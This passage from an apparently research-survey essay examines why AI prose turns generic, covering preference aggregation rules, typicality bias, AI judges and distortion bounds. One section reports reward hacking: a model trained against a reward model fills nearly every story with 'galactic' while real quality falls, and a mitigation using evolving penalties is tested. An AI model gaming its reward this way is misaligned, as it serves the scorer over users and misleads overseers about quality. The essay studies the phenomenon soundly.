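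The most common 1 percent of each model's words accounted for between 46 and 62 percent of all word appearances, compared with 25 percent in a collection of published human poems. This comparison overstates the difference because each model wrote around 70,000 poems, while the human collection has 1,442. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1 percent includes more words and covers more of the text. The finding that particular models have favourite words does not depend on this comparison.

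Names in fiction follow a similar pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3 percent of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model used only 14 names equally often. The most common names depended on the model and the language. Elara was common in Gemma's stories, and Elias in those of several other models. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models repeated other names instead, many of which were not real names.

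Shared habits such as "light" and the river could come from tastes common to most readers or from similar training texts. A habit found in only one family is much harder to explain by pooled taste, unless Google's annotators happened to like pleas. It more likely comes from some detail of one company's data or training that became exaggerated. The AI style is therefore partly shared and partly specific to individual families, and averaging could explain only the shared part.

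The models can write without these habits. Matthews and Hamilton found a long tail of unusual words and rhymes in every model's writing. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors just by changing the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the strongest of these instructions, the most common idea for a topic appeared in about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, down from 48 percent.

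### How shared taste could produce mannered prose

Supporters of the aggregation argument have a good reply to the complaint about mannerism. Suppose that reader i's score for an answer y has a part that all readers share and a part that is personal:

u_i(y) = s(y) + p_i(y)

When a developer averages over many readers with conflicting tastes, the personal parts roughly cancel, leaving only the shared part, s(y). Training therefore doesn't favor a lyrical tone that half of readers love and half dislike, but it strongly favors a neat closing line that everyone likes a little. If the starting model uses such a line in one answer out of 20, and the line wins 60 percent of comparisons, then training at β = 10 multiplies its odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and the line appears in three answers out of four.

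In this case, pooling removes the tastes that divide readers, and strong training exaggerates the ones they share. A style built from common tastes can therefore become very mannered. This explanation also fits the way annotators work, since they seldom see the same stylistic device often enough to tire of it.

On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist about fiction by the Chinese model R1. Nostalgebraist borrowed the term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that impresses at first glance. In one of Alexander's examples, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor "like liquid amber". Alexander thinks it likely that minimally trained people rated such stories and that the models learned a few simple tricks that impressed them. These tricks, such as joining an abstract thing to a concrete one, are easy to produce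 but become grating when they appear every few sentences.

He compares this with a Kenyan writer's account of the essay exam at the end of primary school. Pupils memorized lists of "wow words" and learned to open with a proverb because examiners rewarded both. The writer says people now mistake this style for ChatGPT's. The comparison is helpful, but it also weakens the case against pooling, because pupils developed the style under pressure to impress whoever marked the essay, without any vote among examiners.

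Some evidence suggests that the people and programs judging AI answers favour these devices. Peng and colleagues found that three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher than the same content in the order "Y, not X", even when a separate model had given both versions the same quality scores. One of the other two scored the reversed order higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, favoured the construction just as strongly when the context gave no reason for it. It called the Messi sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it, because it read smoothly and passionately. In two public sets of training comparisons, the chosen answers were 15 and 27 percent more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction.

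Zamaraeva and colleagues report a similar preference for "rather than" among the raters in open datasets, some of whom were people. They suggest that readers credit a careful-sounding contrast in a single answer, but that comparing two answers cannot capture the drawback of meeting it throughout a text. This remains a conjecture, and their own tests of the open model Tülu 3 do not support it, since the model used "rather than" no more after preference training than before. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning and preference training both increased use of the Mandarin construction, but ten of the 12 open models they tested still used it at most about half as often as people. The public training recipes do not reproduce the heavy use found in commercial models, and outsiders cannot see what the companies do differently.

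In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how habits grow during training. They trained a Qwen model to write stories that would score highly on a reward model, which was trained on people's choices between stories. The reward kept rising, but the stories' score on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

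In a second experiment, the same kind of model was trained to reply to counselling patients, this time with a reward model trained on the judgments of clinical psychologists. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. Alexander blames untrained raters for the superficial tricks, but this habit developed even though the raters were experts.

These experiments support only part of the aggregation argument. They show that strong training can turn a small advantage into a constant habit. But readers probably don't share a taste for the word "galactic", and psychologists have no obvious reason to want most replies to begin in the same way. The reward model may have learned an accidental association, perhaps because a few good examples contained the word. A reward model trained on one person's choices could learn the same kind of association.

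The remedy that Baldo and colleagues tested also suggests that judging answers one at a time is a large part of the problem. Every five training steps, another AI model read 32 answers together, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote penalties for them. With the penalties, the stories scored 60.5 on the benchmark at the end of training, higher than the model's best score without them. In both cases, the main reward came from the same model of many people's pooled choices.

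### Are readers just tired of it?

There may also be little wrong with the prose itself. A good phrase can become tiresome when people meet it in every email, report and advertisement. Alexander partly accepts this. He thinks one showy sentence from an AI-written story basically makes sense, and says its only fault is how often the same trick recurs.

Someone who has hardly read any AI text would be the best person to test this on, because the possible explanations predict different reactions.

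| If the style is... | One short answer | A long text | After months of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bland average | Acceptable, but rarely the favourite among several | Dull | Still dull |
| a set of overused devices | Attractive | Irritating once the devices repeat | Irritating almost at once |
| good prose that has become too common | Attractive | Still attractive | Irritating, even when a person wrote it |

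A single comparison between two short texts would not show whether the AI style is a bland compromise or an attractive trick, because either can win. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study chose the AI excerpt 57 percent of the time, which is consistent with both. To distinguish them, researchers would need to have the new reader pick a favourite from several texts and then read something long.

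The judgments of "rather than" come closest to testing the last row. The two readers regularly review research papers, so they had seen the phrase constantly. If that exposure had made them dislike the phrase itself, it should have bothered them in the 2019 papers too, but it almost never did. This counts against the simplest version of the exposure explanation and suggests that the newer uses are worse.

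A subtler version is still possible, because the readers also saw the sentences around each use, and these may have sounded like AI. Heavy exposure to AI text could have taught them to recognize its overall style and dislike anything that came with it. Fowler's account of losing interest as the suspicion grows sounds much like this. If so, readers new to AI text would not object to the same sentences, and experienced readers would be as hostile to a person who happened to write in that style, like the Kenyan essayist, as to a machine.

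Exposure to AI's style does not always put people off. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research led by Hiromu Yakura at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks on YouTube after its release. Tom Juzek, a linguist whose students found something similar, warns that it is very hard to prove that AI caused the change. But if it did, many people began to use these words after encountering them more often.

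## Shared liking for familiar text as a rival explanation

Suppose every annotator has the same taste. They enjoy plain, lyrical and wry prose equally, but when two drafts of the station description seem equally good, they tend to pick the one that sounds more familiar. A model trained on their choices learns to favour stock phrases, even though no group of annotators was outvoted. On this account, AI prose becomes generic because annotators share a preference for familiar text, and the way developers pool their votes has little to do with it.

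Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took the idea from psychology, where researchers have found that people come to like things they encounter often, and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

### Measuring the liking for typical text

The probability that a base model gives an answer is a rough measure of how ordinary that answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use this to split the score that annotators in effect give an answer y into two parts:

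r(y) = q(y) + α · log π_base(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's true quality and α is the weight that annotators put on typicality. The full formula has another term, which cancels when two answers are compared. If α is zero, only quality counts. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers tends to win.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, the predecessor of Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) also had the higher helpfulness rating. It often did, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

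Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points in an answer's chance of winning when it goes from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. When two answers are one standard deviation apart, the more typical one wins about 59 percent of the time, nearly as often as plain beats each of its rivals in Profile A.

Training can magnify this lead just as it magnifies plain's. Putting the two-part score into the formula for the ideal policy gives

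π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(βq(y))

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training effectively raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the starting model gives three equally good answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If αβ is 2, the power is 3, and the shares become 78, 17 and 5 percent. The derivation works for a single annotator or for many identical ones.

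The estimate of 0.57 can't go directly into this formula, because it is for average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added word. Annotators who judged by whole-answer log-probability would strongly favour very short answers, but in practice they tend to favour long ones. Using the per-token measure throughout, the 59 percent lead corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. At β = 10, that gap multiplies the typical answer's odds by about 33, enough to turn an even split into 97 to 3.

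### Is it a bias, and does everyone share it?

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and coherence, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not hold those qualities fixed. Their regression also has no term for length. Longer answers are usually more predictable per token, because later words have more context before them, so some of α may reflect the well-known preference for long answers.

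A small experiment on stories shows how hard it is to separate typicality from quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tried to produce pairs of stories from one model, Zephyr, that differed only in predictability. Sampling more randomly made the stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a character says that a river "hasn't existed for centuries" and then asks how it can be missing from a map. The two researchers rated eight pairs blind, four made this way and four picked from Zephyr's ordinary output, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Readers who chose the same way in a preference dataset would look biased toward typical text when they were only avoiding nonsense.

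Zhang, Yu and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets, using five base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But the researchers did not match these answers for correctness or anything else, so better answers may simply have been more predictable.

Collecting more votes would not show whether the liking is a bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator a number for how strongly they favour some feature of an answer, such as length. They prove that a developer can estimate from votes how these numbers differ between annotators, as long as enough annotators have judged the same pairs, but not what their average is. If every annotator's number went up by the same amount and the true quality of answers with that feature went down to match, every predicted vote would stay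 the same. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish annotators who all overrate familiar prose from those who correctly judge it to be better. A developer also needs an outside measure of quality, such as the correctness ratings Zhang, Yu and colleagues had.

Differences between annotators matter just as much here. Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted one α for everybody. Their result would be the same if all annotators leaned mildly toward typical text or if half leaned strongly and half not at all. In the second case, familiarity would be another taste on which readers differ, and the rival explanation would partly be a version of the original one. MultiPref identifies each of its 227 annotators, so researchers could estimate a separate α for each person to distinguish the two cases.

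Some of the liking for familiar text may come from the language model a reward model is built on, rather than from annotators. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models on single words and found that common English words tended to get higher scores. For a prompt asking about the "best" thing, this held in all ten models, but in only two after controlling for how positive each word was. For "worst", it held in eight after the same control. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from the base model they were built on, whatever preference data they were trained with. A developer could therefore collect unbiased preference data and still train a reward model that favors familiar text.

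### What verbalized sampling recovers

If post-training has only made typical answers more likely, the model should still be able to produce the others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried to elicit them with a method they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. They reason that a narrowed model gives its most typical response to any request, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a spread of answers.

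On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as a direct request did. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", three direct attempts all began with a woman named Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. Verbalized sampling produced an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. These subjects are more original than the prose. The star story contains the phrase "silent symphony of distant suns", and the email contains "the phantom limb of a friendship". The usual measure of variety mostly compares subject matter, so it would not detect the familiar prose.

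The researchers also asked people to rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

A plain list brought nearly all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the request for probabilities seems to have helped with stories. On factual questions with many right answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried one ingredient of the method, telling Zephyr to write a story to which it would give a probability below 10 percent. The stories were no less predictable and mostly featured apocalypses and hidden rooms. Zephyr is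 a small model, though, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that larger ones benefit more.

In a test with the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, verbalized sampling kept 66.8 percent of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 23.8 percent for direct requests. Much of the variety therefore survives training, but that would also be true if disagreement among annotators, rather than typicality bias, had hidden it. The test also limits how much typicality bias can explain. With direct requests, variety fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO, so about 70 percent of the loss came before the model was trained on preference data.

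In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in models they trained only on examples. The more closely a model fitted its fine-tuning examples, the less varied its stories became. They also found that asking existing assistants for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

### Telling the two explanations apart

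A developer could hire a panel made up only of people who love lyrical prose. If disagreement within the panel is what makes AI writing bland, the trained model should now write in a lyrical voice that many other readers would dislike. If the cause is a liking for familiar text, the model may still turn lyrical, but it will use the most common images in lyrical prose, such as mist like a blanket and a whistle that pierces the silence.

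A better aggregation rule should help in the first case but not in the second, because when everyone ranks the drafts the same way, any sensible rule returns that ranking. In Ferrara and colleagues' main experiment, a shared preference passed through training in this way. They simulated 60 annotators who judged answers signed with various first names. The annotators differed in how much the names swayed them, but on average they favoured one group of names. Given equally good answers, a typical annotator would choose that group's names 73 percent of the time. The individual differences did not cancel this shared preference, and a model that began by using both groups of names equally ended up using the favoured group 96 percent of the time.

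Their correction, which treats part of each vote as bias, removed 81 to 95 percent of that shift. In MultiPref, with real annotators, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO normally adds. But the developer has to name the unwanted feature in advance and decide how common it should be in the finished model. That is fairly easy for length. For typical prose, the developer would have to decide how ordinary the writing should be, which is a judgment about style that can't be made by counting votes.

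The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the closest thing so far to a like-minded panel, mostly rejected prompted AI prose. Their choices are evidence against a strong, universal liking for familiar text, at least if "familiar" means AI-sounding. But nobody trained a model on those choices, and readers who reject one set of clichés may well like others.

### The taste of AI judges

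When one AI model makes all the comparisons, there is no disagreement between annotators to pool at that stage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a lean toward typical answers in four datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 alone. Disagreement between annotators cannot have directly produced the lean in UltraFeedback, although GPT-4 may have learned it from the pooled human choices in its own training.

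In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people and an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rate stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them. One hundred stories came from Reddit and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. It rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities, even surprise. Its ratings fell as stories became less predictable, and people's ratings fell slightly too, most of all for how effective a story was.

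The human ratings may understate the difference between the AI-written and human-written stories. Of the 115 people, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in translation, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones. Anyone who read in Italian therefore read the human-written stories in an AI's wording.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training gives a judge a taste for familiar text. They took two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and used the versions from each stage of training both to write stories and to judge them. The trained versions' stories were less surprising per token, as measured by a base model from the other family, by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and about 24 percent for Zephyr. Nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference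 for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The study had only ten prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tutone and colleagues measured a judge's preferences after training, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how preferences changed during training. A judge can have a preference before post-training begins. OLMo-2's base version already favored the more predictable story by two or three points on an average pair, though Zephyr's base version did not.

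Llama may also have been rewarding the polish of AI stories, or some surface habit they shared, rather than their predictability. When Tutone and colleagues looked only at the AI stories, Llama's ratings no longer fell as stories became less predictable, and if anything rose very slightly. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that AI judges strongly favoured stories by models that reason before they write. Most of those judges were older Llama models, which are unlikely to have learned this preference from reasoning models' text, and the paper suggests that they were responding to features such as sentence length. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that training made judges more easily swayed by a story's length and by which story came first.

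Asking a judge for creativity instead can make its judgments less reliable. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests, the trained judges all passed a test of telling a story from the same words in random order when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", they could no longer reliably tell the two apart, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time.

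### Hurried, one-off judging

An annotator who is paid by the item and has forty more to do may skim the wry draft of the station and miss the joke, while the plain draft loses nothing when skimmed. If text seems better because it is easy to read, haste should strengthen the effect, and part of α would then reflect working conditions more than taste.

Single comparisons add to the problem because a stock phrase bothers a reader little the first time. Lambert writes on Interconnects that many of the people preparing a new Olmo model thought models with lower scores on AlpacaEval and LMArena, two rankings built from one-off comparisons, suited their needs better, though this is one team's impression. A better test would have the same annotators judge the same pairs with and without time pressure, to see whether α falls when they have more time. If it did, paying annotators by the hour would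 help, while a like-minded panel or a new aggregation rule could not.

### How the two explanations combine

Skobelev and colleagues list typicality bias and Borda-style pooling as separate mechanisms, both of which persist however many comparisons a developer collects. They can also reinforce each other. The bland draft wins in Profile A only because the lyrical and wry camps both rank it second, and their disagreement doesn't explain why they would. A shared liking for familiar text would explain it, since a reader who loves neither of two drafts may choose the one that sounds more normal.

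In Profile B, where 52 percent of readers prefer lyrical to plain, a mild liking for familiar text would be enough to change the majority vote. If the plain draft is one standard deviation more typical and readers favor typical text as strongly as they did in HelpSteer, lyrical's share would drop to about 43 percent by a rough calculation. Plain would then win under both majority voting and Bradley-Terry scoring. To get the lyrical draft, a developer would have to switch to majority voting and also correct for the liking for familiar text. Correcting for it but keeping Bradley-Terry scoring would leave plain ahead by its original narrow lead of 0.08.

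## Aggregation rules that could preserve minority tastes

Developers who want to keep lyrical and wry prose through training could pool people's choices differently. Profile A is a useful test because four readers in five favour a distinctive voice, but plain wins under both standard rules. As before, the two large camps (40 percent of readers each) value their favourite draft at 10, plain at 3 and the third draft at 0, while the plain camp values plain at 6 and the others at 2. Most of the rules below use only the rankings, but the values show how satisfied readers would be with the outcome.

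### Keeping the size of the split

The smallest change is to train on vote shares instead of majority labels. In Profile A, this keeps plain prose's lead at about 0.4, so lyrical and wry prose fade more slowly, but strong training still crowds them out.

Collecting several votes on every pair is expensive, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to estimate the split instead. They had the model Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness, and turned the result into a margin m, which is 0 for a five-to-five split and 1 for a unanimous one. The reward model's penalty for each comparison becomes

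−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A large margin pushes the scores further apart. With the 60-to-40 split in Profile A, the margin m is 0.2, and fitting the formula to readers' individual choices gives plain a lead of 0.45, slightly more than before. The gaps for pairs on which readers broadly agree grow much more, so the gap for the disputed pair shrinks only relative to those.

To test the method, three annotators looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each one. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With so few pairs, the rise could be due to chance. The pairs came from general datasets of questions, chats and summaries, so the test had little to do with literary style, and nobody trained a writing model on the new scores. Padmakumar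 and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether a language model's repeated judgments resemble the disagreements of real people.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A more ambitious approach drops the single score. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible answers that no other set of probabilities beats on average. If p is the lottery and q is any rival, then

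sum over all y and z of p(y) · q(z) · [P(y beats z) − P(z beats y)] ≥ 0

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward this target. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes it as a symmetric two-player game. Each player offers an answer, a randomly chosen person picks one, and the goal is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In practice, the model usually plays against versions of itself.

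A maximal lottery can mix several answers, but when there is a Condorcet winner, it chooses that answer every time. In Profile A, plain beats each rival by 60 to 40, so a model that wrote even a few lyrical answers would lose on average to one that wrote only plain ones. The maximal lottery is therefore 100 percent plain.

In Profile B, where 52 percent of readers favour lyrical prose, the lottery always selects it. A distinctive voice therefore does better under the lottery than under Bradley-Terry scoring, which ranks plain prose first. Lyrical prose also wins regardless of how many wry drafts the developer puts in the pool. But the 28 percent of readers who favour wry prose still get nothing they like.

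The lottery mixes answers when majorities form a cycle, as they do for the three readers described earlier. In that case, it gives each draft a third of the probability. Ties between leading answers can also allow a mixture.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which they trained to name a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. They generated 2,048 comparisons from invented populations. When three people in five ranked blue first but red had the highest Borda score, standard training produced red almost every time and a form of Nash learning produced blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time. The predictions held for a language model choosing among three one-word answers, but the test did not involve style.

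Developers normally add a pull back toward the starting model here too, which leaves some variety. With a pull of strength τ, Nash learning in Profile A multiplies plain's odds against each rival by e^(0.1/τ), where 0.1 is plain's advantage in win rate over the other two. Standard training multiplies the same odds by e^(0.405β). The two methods would therefore produce the same range of mixtures, from equal shares to all plain, and a developer could get as much variety from standard training by choosing a smaller β.

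### Putting the least satisfied camp first

A developer could also try to protect minorities directly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. They first sort annotators into groups by repeating two steps: assigning each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, then retraining each reward model on its group's choices. Once the groups settle, they train the language model, trying at every step to raise the score of the group that is currently worst off.

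If the model has to give one answer in Profile A, this rule also picks plain, because every camp values plain at 3 or more, while each of the other drafts is worth 0 to at least one camp. Plain would still win if the two large camps valued it only slightly above zero. Fairness between groups can therefore make a model's writing blander.

A mixture does better. Suppose the model writes lyrical and wry answers with probability l each and plain ones the rest of the time. The average value to each large camp is

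10l + 3(1 − 2l) = 3 + 4l

and to the plain camp

6(1 − 2l) + 2 · 2l = 6 − 8l

The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at l = 1/4. The model's output is then 25 percent lyrical, 50 percent plain and 25 percent wry, and every camp gets an average of 4. The distinctive voices remain, but half the output is plain even though only a fifth of readers like plain prose best.

A camp's size does not affect this result. If the plain camp made up 1 percent of readers, the model would still write plain half the time. If that camp disappeared, the best mixture would be half lyrical and half wry. Whether a developer counts a few people as a separate group can therefore decide much of the model's style.

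The mixture also depends on where each camp's scale starts, which the data can't determine because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If the developer gives each camp's least favourite draft a score of zero, the plain camp's values become 4, 0 and 0, and the best mixture is 83 percent plain. If the developer instead adds 3 points to all the plain camp's original values, the best mixture contains no plain.

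Chakraborty and colleagues first tried their method on GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the artificial training data, 80 percent of the annotators preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Standard training made the reviews positive but not short, while the new method made them positive and short. Length is part of style, so this is some evidence that the method can protect a stylistic minority. But a review can easily be both short and positive, and it is much harder to write a sentence that pleases both readers who like lyrical prose and readers who like wry prose.

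A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted the majority's choices 72 percent of the time but the minority's only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

They then compared the trained models' answers with the original Tulu2-7B's, again using GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged across three pairs of groups, the group that had been the minority in the lopsided data preferred the standard model's answers to the original's 45 percent of the time, and the MaxMin model's 57 percent. But standard training with equal numbers from both groups reached 53 percent, so balancing the annotators accounted for much of the improvement. The comparison used only 50 prompts, too few to measure the remaining difference well. *MPO* (2025) adds that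 the method can be unstable in training and requires a lot of computation because it needs several reward models.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can keep several coherent tastes side by side instead of looking for one compromise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small collection of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the assistant.

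For Profile A, an ensemble could reproduce every vote exactly by combining a lyrical and a wry reward model, weighted 40 percent each, with two versions of a plain one, weighted 10 percent each. A single reward model that only ranks the drafts would in effect predict that everybody prefers plain to lyrical, when only 60 percent do. Even the best such ranking would have an average squared error of 0.19 across the three pairs.

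Halpern and colleagues start with one reward model, train another to correct the remaining errors, and keep adding models in this way. The developer does not need to know which annotator made which choice. They proved that finding a perfect ensemble can be computationally very hard, but that a small one can come close. The number of reward models needed to bring the average squared error down to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In their tests, the ensembles matched annotators' votes better than the best possible single ranking. They did not test how varied the resulting prose would be.

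A close match to the votes can still misrepresent readers' tastes. In a different population, Profile C, 60 percent of readers rank plain first and 40 percent rank it last, with each group evenly divided between lyrical and wry. As in Profile A, plain beats both rivals by 60 to 40, and lyrical and wry tie. But in Profile A only one reader in five ranks plain first. Anonymous comparisons, however many are collected, therefore can't show whether plain is bland, as in Profile A, or popular, as in Profile C.

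Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that fits the votes. In the station example, even an ensemble that happened to fit Profile C would still give weight to distinctive voices. Plain wins 60 percent of each of its two comparisons, so in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the members that rank plain first must hold between 20 and 60 percent of the weight. Members that rank lyrical or wry first hold the remaining 40 to 80 percent.

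An approximate match offers less protection. Two equally weighted reward models, one lyrical and one wry, would have an average squared error of only 0.007 in Profile A, but neither would rank the plain style first. A developer could therefore lose the favourite style of a fifth of readers and hardly see it in the error.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models with extreme preferences while keeping the ensemble close to calibrated. The method treats a model as an outlier only if its disagreement with a random annotator is at least twice the lowest possible, so it need not remove minority styles. In Profile A, the lyrical reward model disagrees with a random annotator on 50 percent of the pairs, compared with 43 percent for a plain one.

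A system with several versions of the assistant needs a way to decide which one answers. It could pick a version at random in proportion to its weight, so that in Profile A 40 percent of answers would be lyrical, 20 percent plain and 40 percent wry. It could also show the user several answers, or use the version that best fits a preference the user has stated. Merging the answers into one consensus text is also possible, but might bring back the blandness the ensemble was meant to avoid.

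### How satisfied would readers be?

The choice between these options matters more than the choice of voting rule. For each outcome, the table gives the average value for readers in Profile A and for the least satisfied camp.

| What readers get | How it could come about | All readers | Least satisfied camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | Strong Bradley-Terry training, Nash learning, or MaxMin with one answer | 3.6 | 3 |
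| 25% lyrical, 50% plain, 25% wry | MaxMin with a mixture | 4.0 | 4 |
| 40% lyrical, 20% plain, 40% wry | Sampling styles by camp size | 4.24 | 2.8 |
| Lyrical only | Choosing a draft with the highest average value | 4.4 | 0 |
| Their choice of lyrical or wry | Showing two answers | 8.4 | 2 |
| Their own favourite | Matching styles to readers, or showing all three | 9.2 | 6 |

When every reader gets the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, the average must lie between 3.6 and 4.4. A better voting rule can therefore add at most 0.8 to the average from serving only plain prose, while giving each reader their favourite adds 5.6. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this kind of shortfall "option-value loss", the value lost when training fixes one set of priorities instead of leaving a menu to choose from once the user's wants are known.

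Sampling styles in proportion to camp size preserves minority styles in the model's overall output, but it does little for individual readers. A reader who loves lyrical prose gets it two times in five and gets wry prose just as often. Showing lyrical and wry answers side by side serves readers much better and requires no information about them, but they have to read two answers each time.

These figures depend on how much the large camps like plain prose. In the earlier variation where they value it at 8, sampling by camp size averages 5.04, against 7.6 for plain prose alone. A developer who mixed in distinctive voices for fairness would then make most readers worse off. Giving everyone their favourite would still be best, at 9.2, but its advantage over plain prose would shrink to 1.6.

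### How much a rule can lose without knowing the values

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value can be lost by training on comparisons without knowing how much people value each answer. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value any single policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

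They measure values from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses by an individual Bradley-Terry formula, picking y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here u is the person's value for an answer and η is how reliably people choose what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this number, which is different from the optimization strength β used here.)

The bound for Nash learning follows from a short argument, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out. Suppose a reader values the Nash model's answer at u and a rival's answer at v. The chance that the reader picks the Nash answer, minus the chance that the reader picks the rival, satisfies

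2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (η/2)u − cv, where c = 2σ(η) − 1

A Nash model does not lose on average to any rival, including the policy with the highest average value. The left side therefore averages at least zero in that contest, and so must the right side. If W is the Nash model's average value and W* is the highest possible, then (η/2)W ≥ cW*, which gives

W* / W ≤ η / (2c)

When η is 1, people's choices are quite noisy and the limit is 1.08, so readers get at least 92 percent of the achievable value. When η is 10, people nearly always choose what they value more, and the limit is 5. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because they contain less information about how strongly people feel.

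Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning when each person makes only one comparison. With no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the worst-case distortion for standard Bradley-Terry training is at least about η, twice that for Nash learning, and at most proportional to η². When the model has to stay near its starting point, the bound for Nash learning stays the same, but the worst case for standard training can grow exponentially with η.

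*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, is much more favorable to standard training. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. For example, if lyrical drafts are ten times as common in the comparisons as in the model's writing, the mismatch is at least the natural log of 10, or about 2.3.

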